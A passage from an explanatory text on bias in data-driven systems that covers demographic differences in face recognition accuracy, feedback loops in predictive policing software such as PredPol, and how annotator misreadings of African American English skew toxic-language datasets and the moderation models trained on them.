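More balanced training data can help. Western face recognition software has tended to do better on white faces than on East Asian ones, while software from East Asia has tended to do the opposite. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the training data are the likely reason. But equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) cites a Pew Research Center study that trained several models to identify men and women, each on equal numbers of images of men and women.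 Every model was still more accurate for one sex than for the other.

Photographs of different groups can differ even when there are equal numbers of them. BUPT-Balancedface contains equal numbers of images of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but other researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame. The four categories are also questionable, since "Asian" groups Chinese and Japanese people together, and people of mixed ancestry fit none of the categories well.

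Make-up is another difference. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) investigated the errors that *Gender Shades* had found. Changing the skin tone in a picture or cropping out the hair had little effect on the classification, but lip and eye make-up were strong cues that a face was female. Celebrities usually wear make-up when they are photographed, so a model trained on their pictures can learn to associate lipstick with women and then misclassify women who wear none. This probably explains part of the gap between the sexes, though the study doesn't show how much. The developer would have to notice that photographs of women without make-up were missing and add them, since adding more actresses would not help.

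### The newest American results

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software that companies submit voluntarily. It uses large collections of official photographs that the companies have never seen. The best systems are now very accurate on good pictures. At the end of March 2026, the leading system failed to match two mugshots of the same person about once in 500 comparisons. Its threshold was set so that it wrongly matched mugshots of two different people only once in a million comparisons.

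Large differences between groups remain, mostly in false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the software misses true matches mainly when a photo is poor, but makes false matches even when the photos are excellent. A better camera can fix the first problem, for instance when the lighting leaves a dark-skinned face underexposed. False matches become more common in a group if the software gives pairs of different people from that group higher similarity scores, because more of those pairs then pass the threshold set for everyone. Too few examples of the group in the training data can cause this, because the network does not learn which features tell its members apart.

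In the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of NIST's figures from March 2025, the best system wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 among West African women over 65. Averaged over the ten best systems, the false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

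These ratios may be too high. The narrowest groups have the fewest photographs, so their rates are uncertain, and dividing one uncertain rate by another gives an even less certain ratio. Wrong names on visa photos would also count as false matches, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries' records. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the federation that racial groups differ in practice by a factor closer to 1.5. He has a stake in the answer, but he also sees data that outsiders do not.

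Whether a ratio between two groups' error rates matters depends on how high the rates are. If software fails once in a billion tries for one group and twice in a billion for another, few people will notice. But false matches add up in a search through a large gallery, because it makes many comparisons. At a rate of one false match in 15,000, comparing a photo with 1,000 people of the same group produces 0.07 false matches on average. At one in 50, it produces 20. Police would set a stricter threshold than that, and some search software doesn't compare pairs one at a time, so NIST advises testing searches directly.

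### Police searches in Britain

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has run such a test on software that every British police force uses. Officers can use it to compare a face from CCTV or a phone video with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports around 25,000 searches a month.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteer's picture was in the gallery for 3,513 searches and missing for another 3,914, in which any match was false.

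The researchers also had to choose between a representative sample and a sufficient one. Black people make up 4.0% of the population of England and Wales, so a representative group of 401 would have included about 16 Black people, but the test included 111.

The threshold made an enormous difference:

| Threshold | Correct match found, everyone | False match, white people | False match, Asian people | False match, Black people |
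|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches with a Black woman's photograph produced a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men. Only 60 Black women took part, so the 9.9% figure could easily be off by several percentage points, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. A test that compared only Black and white people, or only men and women, would not have shown this difference.

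At a threshold of 0.9, the false matches disappear, but the rate of correct matches now differs by race. The software finds the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. The strict threshold is still safer for the people in the gallery, because a missed match mostly harms the investigation, while a false one can turn an innocent person into a suspect.

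A false match puts at risk someone whose photograph is in the database, since the person in the CCTV picture is somebody else. Most false matches come from the same group as the person in the probe, the picture police search with, so the risk also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated this effect at a threshold of 0.7. With equal numbers of probes from each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches and white men 4%. With probes in proportion to actual arrests, the shares were 9% and 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of probes can matter more than the bias of the software. That is true, but Black women were still overrepresented in the adjusted figures, because they were only about 1% of the people arrested in the data it used, while white men were about 69%.

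According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, internal documents show that police had known about the bias for more than a year, and that forces got a corrective measure overturned after complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard about the bias only a week before issuing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The police were also using an old version of the software, and the developer told Biometric Update that later versions had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

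The Home Office has since bought replacement software from another company, Idemia. In December 2025 its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reported accurate settings "at which there is no significant demographic variation in performance". By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the software, which forces can adopt from 2027, as "without bias". That is a stronger claim. When the laboratory tested the old software at a threshold of 0.85, it found false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for white people, and judged the variation too small to be statistically significant. A test with a few hundred volunteers can miss a difference that would affect many people over 300,000 searches a year.

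### Consent, and what European law asks of the data

The people in the early face collections never agreed to take part. Copying pictures that were already online was convenient, and asking permission would have removed most of that convenience. For the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025, Sony AI asked permission, which is slower. The dataset contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their pictures later. They also described their own ancestry, age and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from a face, as the labellers for *Gender Shades* partly did.

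Each picture also comes with details such as lighting, camera and hairstyle, which help researchers find out why a system fails. When Sony used the dataset to test existing systems, some were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her", apparently in part because their hairstyles varied more. The dataset has about one fiftieth as many people as MS-Celeb-1M, which makes it much too small to train a modern face recognition system. Developers will need other data to fix the problems they find with it.

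Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include software for identifying people at a distance. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must also suit the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must check the data for gaps and likely biases, and take steps to prevent and correct those biases. The Act also allows them to process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, where they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. This addresses the problem at St George's, where nobody could compare applicants by race because the form did not ask about it.

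The article sets no minimum number of people per group. "Sufficiently representative" could mean the right proportions or enough examples, and a developer who satisfies one reading may fail the other. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification. Since February 2025, another part of the Act has banned systems that build face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV.

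### What equal accuracy leaves open

American police arrested Christopher Gatlin for a brutal assault after face recognition software suggested him as a match for a grainy picture of a man in a hood with part of his face hidden. The police had no other evidence for the match. Gatlin, who was innocent, spent 17 months in jail, and it took two years to clear his name. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the US by March 2026, mostly of Black people.

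If the software had been equally likely to pick out an innocent white man, Gatlin could not have complained that it treated him worse than a white man, but he would still have spent 17 months in jail because of a picture that could not identify anyone. Police jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and she lost her home. Her complaint is as strong as his, and it does not depend on how the software treats other groups.

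The Home Office answers that software never decides anything. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at each match and find other evidence before acting. These rules are sensible, and following them would probably have saved Gatlin. But police inspectors who examined British practice in 2026 found that some investigators did not know a match is only a lead, and others made too few further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* report. Human checking also has a more basic weakness, because software is now often better than people at comparing faces and tends to fail on the hardest pictures, where an officer is also likely to be fooled.

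Some critics want the police to stop using face recognition altogether. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, presents the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous in police hands "whether it is fully accurate or not". More accurate software would not meet this objection and might strengthen it, because a government that can reliably identify everyone at a protest has more power over the protesters than one that often misidentifies them.

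Supporters of police face recognition can point to results. The UK Parliament's research office, POST, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the London police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct, and that they led to 962 arrests. Police in New Delhi have used face recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children. The British government plans a new law and a watchdog that could go to court to stop a force from using the technology. Its consultation found strong public support for police use, along with a demand for safeguards. A ban would harm victims of crime, and critics need to say why that harm is worth accepting. But much of the dispute is about how much power the police should have, which accuracy figures can't settle either.

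They also leave out how officers choose whom to scan. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone on a smartphone and search for the face on the spot. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those scanned this way in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), but only about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested there. The force says it is reviewing its approach. Officers' choices also shape the gallery, because a person's photograph enters the custody database only after an officer arrests them.

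## Predictive policing in Oakland and where crime is recorded

Crime records, like the custody database, depend partly on what the police do. An offence enters the records only if an officer comes across it or somebody reports it. Predictive policing software uses these records to forecast where crime will happen, so that police can send patrols there. If the police have recorded a larger share of the crime in some neighbourhoods than in others, officers who follow the forecasts will tend to return to places they already watch.

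### Recorded crime as a sample of crime

American victims reported only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes between 1973 and 2005, according to an analysis of victim surveys cited in *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018). Men and non-white victims were less likely to report. People also report less when they distrust the police. After officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, the city's minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls. Police records can therefore understate crime in neighbourhoods that distrust the police.

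Heavy patrolling has the opposite effect, especially for offences such as drug possession, which have no victim to report them. In the 1990s New York's police began to pursue minor offences aggressively, and shifted their marijuana enforcement from tourist areas and the subway to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. Arrests for having marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. The unit that patrolled public housing went from no such arrests to 3,769.

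Eberhardt (2026) reports in *After 23 Years of Oversight, Oakland’s Police Reform Offers New Hope* that stops of Black civilians in Oakland, California, fell by 43% after the police department introduced new policies and training. Software trained on records of stops would have learned quite different patterns before and after the reform, even if residents' behavior had not changed.

This sampling bias is harder to correct than deliberate oversampling, because a police force doesn't know what share of offences it missed in each district. Risk scores for defendants often use arrests to measure crime, so they have the same weakness. *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2024) notes that few researchers have tried to measure the resulting bias.

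### The Oakland simulation

To find out how far police records depart from actual crime, a researcher needs a measure of crime that does not come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, built such a measure by estimating how many illegal drug users lived in each part of Oakland. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a federal survey of the general public, with a synthetic population, which is an artificial list of residents that matches the city's real demographics area by area.

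The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, so the number of users mostly followed population density. In the police records for 2010, however, drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then gave the city's drug crime records to an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software. It divides a city into small squares and borrows its mathematics from models of earthquake aftershocks. For each square it estimates a crime rate at time *t*:

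λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

μ is the square's long-term background rate. Each recorded crime, committed at time *t*ᵢ, temporarily raises the estimate. θ sets the size of the increase and ω sets how quickly it fades. The police patrol the squares with the highest estimates. PredPol's founders described the system as race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes. But an offence that nobody recorded adds nothing to the estimate.

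For each day of 2011, Lum and Isaac noted which squares the algorithm would have flagged. Estimated drug use was about the same in every racial group, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. It would also have targeted low-income households disproportionately.

This was a simulation, and no officer in Oakland followed these forecasts. Motherboard reports that the city's police considered buying PredPol but decided against it. A critic whose reply is in the AI Incident Database says the company neither predicts drug crime nor uses arrests, because it knows the results would be discriminatory. That is a fair defence of the product, but the critic also concedes that data on drug crimes and arrests would produce the problem Lum and Isaac described.

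Lum answered several objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016). She and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare police records with public health surveys. Their data also included reports that had not led to an arrest. Isaac points out that some police departments wanted to forecast drug crime, and cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco's police that the company predicted drug crime.

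A better objection is that the survey shows where drug users live, while the police record where they find drugs. Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. Street dealing may still be concentrated in a few places, so drug crime is probably less evenly spread than the survey estimate suggests. But this concentration is unlikely to account for a 200-fold difference.

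### How a forecast produces its own evidence

In their first simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would not change how much crime the police discovered. In the second, they had officers record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm gave increasingly high odds that most crime was in the targeted squares.

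A small invented example shows how this can happen. Two districts have exactly the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 recorded incidents in district A and 40 in district B. The police have one patrol a day, and it always finds one incident wherever it goes. The records after 100 days depend on how the police choose the district:

| Patrol rule | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
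|---|---|---|---|
| Always the district with more records | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| At random, in proportion to the records (average) | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| By tossing a fair coin (average) | 110 | 90 | 55% |

Under the first rule, the patrol never visits B, so nobody discovers that B has just as much crime as A. The second rule doesn't correct the original error either. On the first day, A has a 60% chance of getting the patrol, so its expected total is 60.6 records out of 101, which is still 60%. The same calculation applies on every later day. Only the coin toss brings the records closer to the truth, because it doesn't use them to decide where the patrol goes. After 1,000 days, A's average share would be about 51%.

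*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this process with an urn model. The urn contains red balls for incidents recorded in one district and black balls for those in the other. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the person drawing adds another ball of that colour.

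When crime rates are equal, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value whose probability distribution depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with 60 red balls out of 100, the share will settle between roughly 50% and 70% about 19 times out of 20. A police force whose figures settled in this way might take them for a reliable measurement, although they would contain no information about the true crime rates.

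Unequal crime rates lead to a worse result. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. If the police divided their visits evenly, B would supply 11/21 of the new records, about 52%, which is the right share. But the urn sends patrols to B slightly more often, so B's share of new records rises above 52%, which brings still more patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B.

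With rates this close and 50 records in each district at the start, B would need on the order of a trillion records before it held 90% of the total. The process is much faster when the gap is wider, or when the system discards old records, because recent patrols then count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% daily chance of being discarded. In proportion to its incidents, the first neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share of patrols moved towards 100%.

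Their correction discounts incidents found where a patrol was likely to be. After each discovery, someone draws a second ball, and the new record counts only if its colour differs from the first. If A gets 90% of patrols, the police discard 90% of the incidents they find there and 10% of those they find in B. With equal crime in both areas and one discovery per patrol, 100 patrols would find 90 incidents in A and 10 in B, and the police would keep 9 from each. They could instead keep every incident and weight it by the inverse of the chance of a patrol there, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample.

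When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's data in this way, its simulated forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct rate. The method works only if every district has some chance of being visited. It would not help a force that always patrols the district with more records, because that force would have no discoveries from the other district to count.

Crimes that residents report need different treatment, since people can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that including such reports weakens the loop without removing it, so they applied the discount only to incidents that officers discovered. Their proof assumes that reports and discoveries track true crime rates, and they acknowledge that the correction may fail otherwise. If residents of one district have stopped calling the police, adjusting for patrols won't correct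 for the crimes they no longer report.

### The Los Angeles trial

The best evidence in PredPol's favour comes from real patrols. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had also worked on the original trial of the algorithm, whose authors had ties to PredPol.

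Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side, and patrolled them when they had time. The algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days, and a police analyst chose them on the others. The officers did not know who had made the map. The targets were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the algorithm used crimes people had reported, not arrests.

Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests of Black, Latino and white people and found no significant difference in their proportions between the two kinds of day. These are the figures for Black people, with the number of arrests in North Hollywood adjusted for its smaller number of algorithm days:

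| Division | Share of all arrests, analyst days | Share of all arrests, algorithm days | Arrests inside analyst's boxes | Arrests inside algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 11.5% | 10.8% | 2 of 33 | 9 of 61 |
| North Hollywood | 14.9% | 14.9% | 9 of 34 | 15 of 57 |
| Southwest | 66.4% | 67.3% | 71 of 102 | 158 of 208 |

The division-wide shares are almost identical. Total arrests in each division also changed little, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger number of crimes in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime were about the same under both methods in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill.

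Inside the boxes, the Black share of arrests was higher on algorithm days in Foothill and Southwest. The differences were not statistically significant, but with such small numbers, the trial could have missed a moderate effect where the forecasts mattered most.

The trial shows that, for these crimes, replacing an analyst with the algorithm did not noticeably change the ethnic mix of arrests, but it cannot show that the mix was fair. Analysts and the algorithm could both have relied on records with the same skew and sent officers to the same overpoliced areas, in which case the ethnic shares would match on both kinds of day even if they were unjust. The admissions program at St George's passed a similar test when its decisions matched those of the staff it replaced. Brantingham and colleagues say that their analysis gives no guidance on whether arrests are systematically biased. They also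 had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

The trial was also not designed to detect a feedback loop. The two methods alternated within the same divisions, so records created on an algorithm day could influence an analyst's map the next day, and a loop would have affected both sides of the comparison.

The results from Oakland and Los Angeles are compatible because the studies used different kinds of records. Burglary victims often call the police even when no patrol is nearby, while the police find most drug possession by looking for it. Brantingham and colleagues themselves warn that there may be reason for pessimism if a system predicts arrests, or crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

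They also ask whether the police would be negligent if they ignored an accurate forecast for fear of bias. The question is fair, but the benefit in this trial was uncertain. Reported crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, calls the algorithm's advantage statistically significant, but Brantingham and colleagues consider the estimates too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm did better.

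### When patrols prevent crime

Patrols can deter crime as well as record it, which complicates the idea of a feedback loop. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2021) studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used in its daily forecasts. The software kept calculating which map boxes it would have selected under the old settings, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they would have been told to patrol without the change.

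Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that it had moved to the surrounding area. This would weaken a feedback loop, because if a patrol prevents burglaries in a box, the box has fewer new records, its forecast falls and the patrol moves elsewhere. But recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise where police were present. A system that used those records could keep sending officers back, though the software in this jurisdiction did not use them.

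Patrols also had unequal effects on arrests. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell significantly, but Black people did not benefit to the same extent. There was weaker evidence that more Black people were arrested in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion. Jabri describes a trade-off between preventing crime and equity. Residents of the targeted areas may well experience both sides of it, since they are the most likely to be spared a burglary and to be stopped by police.

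### Cities that stopped, and governments that are expanding

The Markup (2021) examined more than 5.9 million real PredPol predictions for dozens of American police departments and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. Unequal targeting was therefore not confined to the Oakland simulation. However, some of the targeted neighbourhoods may have had more crime, so we can't tell from these findings how much of the difference came from biased records.

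By then several cities had rejected predictive policing. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, after years of local resistance. Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing that June, and Oakland's council voted unanimously for a ban in January 2021. In Chicago, the developers of a crime-prediction algorithm showed that it exhibited "enforcement bias", or disproportionate police action in certain neighbourhoods. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), an interview study about that algorithm, describes widespread disagreement over how to respond to such findings.

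Britain is expanding its use of predictive policing. Amnesty International UK counted at least 33 police forces that had used predictive systems, 32 of which had used systems that predict where crime will happen, and argues that the data behind them are discriminatory. In August 2025 the government announced a crime map covering England and Wales, which it wants in operation by 2030. In *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, it promised an initial £4 million, with prototypes due by April 2026. According to the trade body techUK, the police reform White Paper of January 2026 also proposed an integrated crime mapping system.

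The planned map is meant to predict knife crime and find early signs of anti-social behaviour. It will draw on data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records, the locations of past incidents and the behaviour of known offenders. Reports of stabbings from hospitals or victims do not depend on where officers were patrolling, but records of anti-social behaviour may depend heavily on where officers and residents look for it. The developers would need to know which incidents patrols discovered, and how likely a patrol was to be there, to use the correction that Ensign and colleagues propose.

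The US Border Patrol has applied prediction to drivers. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a program, first reported in 2025, that scans number-plate camera records and flags "suspicious" driving patterns so that officers can pull people over. According to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, the news site 404 Media reported in September 2026 that Border Patrol units were also analysing Americans' financial activity and passing intelligence to local police.

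Such a program has a selective labels problem, because searches reveal only what is in the cars that officers stop. Drivers can also object to it without comparing groups. In September 2025, an officer who claimed to be from the FBI stopped a woman on a multistate road trip and told her that her driving pattern was suspicious. Even if the software flagged drivers of every race equally often, a long road trip would not be evidence of a crime.

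## Toxic-language datasets and the people who label them

Researchers who study abuse on social media can copy millions of posts, but the posts come without labels. Somebody has to read each one and decide whether it is toxic, a loose term that covers hate speech, insults and other abuse. Moderation software trained on those decisions will repeat them, including those made because the reader misunderstood the writer.

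### How a post gets its label

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues built one of the most widely used datasets. They searched Twitter for words from Hatebase, an online list of terms that internet users identified as hate speech, and took a random sample of about 25,000 tweets. Workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The researchers gave the workers a definition of hate speech and told them to consider context, because even a very offensive word does not always make a tweet hateful.

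At least three people labelled each tweet, and the majority vote became its label. According to *HateCheck* (2020), 92% of the tweets had exactly three annotators. The votes were unanimous for only about two thirds of the tweets, but the final label is the same whether the vote was three to none or two to one. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), which deliberately included difficult tweets, annotators all agreed on about 43% of them.

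Majority voting is a sensible way to remove careless mistakes. If each of three workers is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The calculation fails if the workers make the same mistake for the same reason, such as not knowing a dialect. Take four invented tweets in a dialect that only one of three annotators knows:

| Tweet | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 (knows the dialect) | Final label |
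|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting with a slur that the group now uses among friends | Offensive | Offensive | Fine | Offensive |
| Complaint about a late bus, with a word that is mild in the dialect | Offensive | Offensive | Fine | Offensive |
| Praise in slang that sounds like an insult | Offensive | Offensive | Fine | Offensive |
| Insult without any swear words | Fine | Fine | Offensive | Fine |

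If the third annotator understood the tweets correctly, all four labels are wrong. A developer who screened workers by how often they agree with the majority would then dismiss the only annotator who understood the tweets.

Collecting more votes per tweet makes this worse. Suppose 20% of the available workers know the dialect. If one randomly chosen worker labels each tweet, workers who know the dialect decide 20% of the labels. With three votes per tweet, they have a majority on only about 10% of tweets, and with five votes on about 6%.

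Differences in real datasets are smaller. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) examined a dataset in which 1,481 people judged whether texts were positive or negative. White annotators' agreement with the majority label averaged 0.42 and Black annotators' averaged 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individuals differed much more than these group averages did, and about a third of all annotators had very low agreement with the majority.

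### The 2019 study of African American English

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Many but not all Black Americans use it, as do some other people. Researchers also call it African American Vernacular English or African American Language.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) looked for it in Davidson's dataset and in a larger one from *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used software that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in the dialect. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both correlations remained when the researchers excluded the tweets containing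 any given word, so no single word was responsible.

These correlations do not prove that the annotators were wrong. Davidson's team had searched for tweets containing listed words, and the search could have picked out unusually offensive tweets in one dialect. But models trained on the labels also made more mistakes on tweets in African American English. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the model trained on Davidson's data flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. For the other dataset's "abusive" label, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%.

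Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The first model correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of the others. Annotators had probably labeled most of the dialect tweets in this dataset offensive, so a model that flagged nearly all of them would usually match the labels.

The false positive rates may understate the problem, because they are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. Suppose annotators wrongly label 40 of 100 harmless dialect tweets as offensive, and a model copies every label. Its measured false positive rate is zero, but its true rate is 40%. If it also copies the labels for every other group, it satisfies equalized odds as measured against those labels.

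Sap and colleagues then ran both models on tweets from outside the datasets. The models labelled tweets in African American English "offensive" or "abusive" more than twice as often as white-aligned tweets. In a collection of tweets by users who had reported their own race, the first model labelled Black people's tweets "offensive" about 1.5 times as often as white people's. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar bias with all five datasets they tested.

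These comparisons depend on the assumption that people are equally likely to write something toxic in either dialect. Comparing sentences with the same meaning avoids that assumption. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave a score of 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African American English consider harmless.

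To find out whether annotators would judge differently if they knew more about the author, Sap and colleagues collected new labels for 1,351 tweets. Five people rated each tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

| Information shown with the tweet | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to me |
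|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. They show that the label depends on what the annotator knows about the speaker. But 30.1% isn't necessarily the correct figure, because the instructions strongly hinted at a lower rating by saying that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

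### Why nobody has to be hostile

A worker who has never heard a slur used in a friendly way can honestly label such a use offensive. The annotators of Founta's dataset saw no profile or earlier conversation that might have corrected them. Davidson and colleagues suspect some of their workers skimmed the tweets and reacted to individual words. When three people label a tweet, two who make the same mistake outvote the third, and a model trained on the labels then applies that mistake to everyone who writes in a similar way.

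Annotators' prejudice can still affect the labels. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions that measured racist beliefs. People with higher scores were slightly more likely to call posts in African American English racist (a correlation of 0.09), but no more likely to call them offensive. They also rated posts that disparaged Black people as less offensive, and this association was much stronger (a correlation of −0.51). On this evidence, prejudiced annotators do more damage by missing abuse than by flagging harmless dialect.

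The researchers expected Black and white annotators to differ in how offensive they found the dialect posts, but found no significant difference. Only 13% of the participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. But people of the same race also disagree about the dialect, and many non-Black people use it online. So a developer who wants annotators like the third one in the vote table can't just recruit by race, and has to test whether they know the dialect.

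### Removing the bias from the model or from the labels

Correct labels can still produce a biased model. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes how a model can treat terms for groups of people as signs of toxicity when those terms appear too often in abusive examples. A developer can fix this by adding harmless posts that mention those groups. Adding more posts in African American English, however, would not help if the same annotators mislabelled the new posts too.

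Some researchers have left the labels unchanged and tried to stop the model from associating dialect with toxicity. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training, which penalises a model if the dialect of a text can be predicted from the model's internal representation of it. They reported a substantial fall in false positives for African American English. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) judged the improvement small and tried other methods on Founta's data.

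One of their methods trains two models together. The first uses only the estimated dialect, which encourages the second to rely on other information. The developer then discards the first model. Other methods keep a third of the training data and remove tweets that are so easy to classify that a model may be getting them right by a shortcut.

Zhou and colleagues compared these methods with changing the labels. They had the language model GPT-3 rewrite dialect tweets in white-aligned English. If annotators had called the original toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label to harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on tweets in African American English. The last two columns of the table show how often each model flagged tweets whose authors had reported their race:

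| Method | False positive rate, African American English | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, Black authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Two models trained together | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Removing easily predicted tweets | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Keeping only the hardest tweets | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Changing labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Relabelling worked best, though the model still flagged Black authors about one and a half times as often as white authors. Its score on the original test labels fell by less than one point. Those labels contain the same bias, so a fairer model can look less accurate when measured against them, as at St George's.

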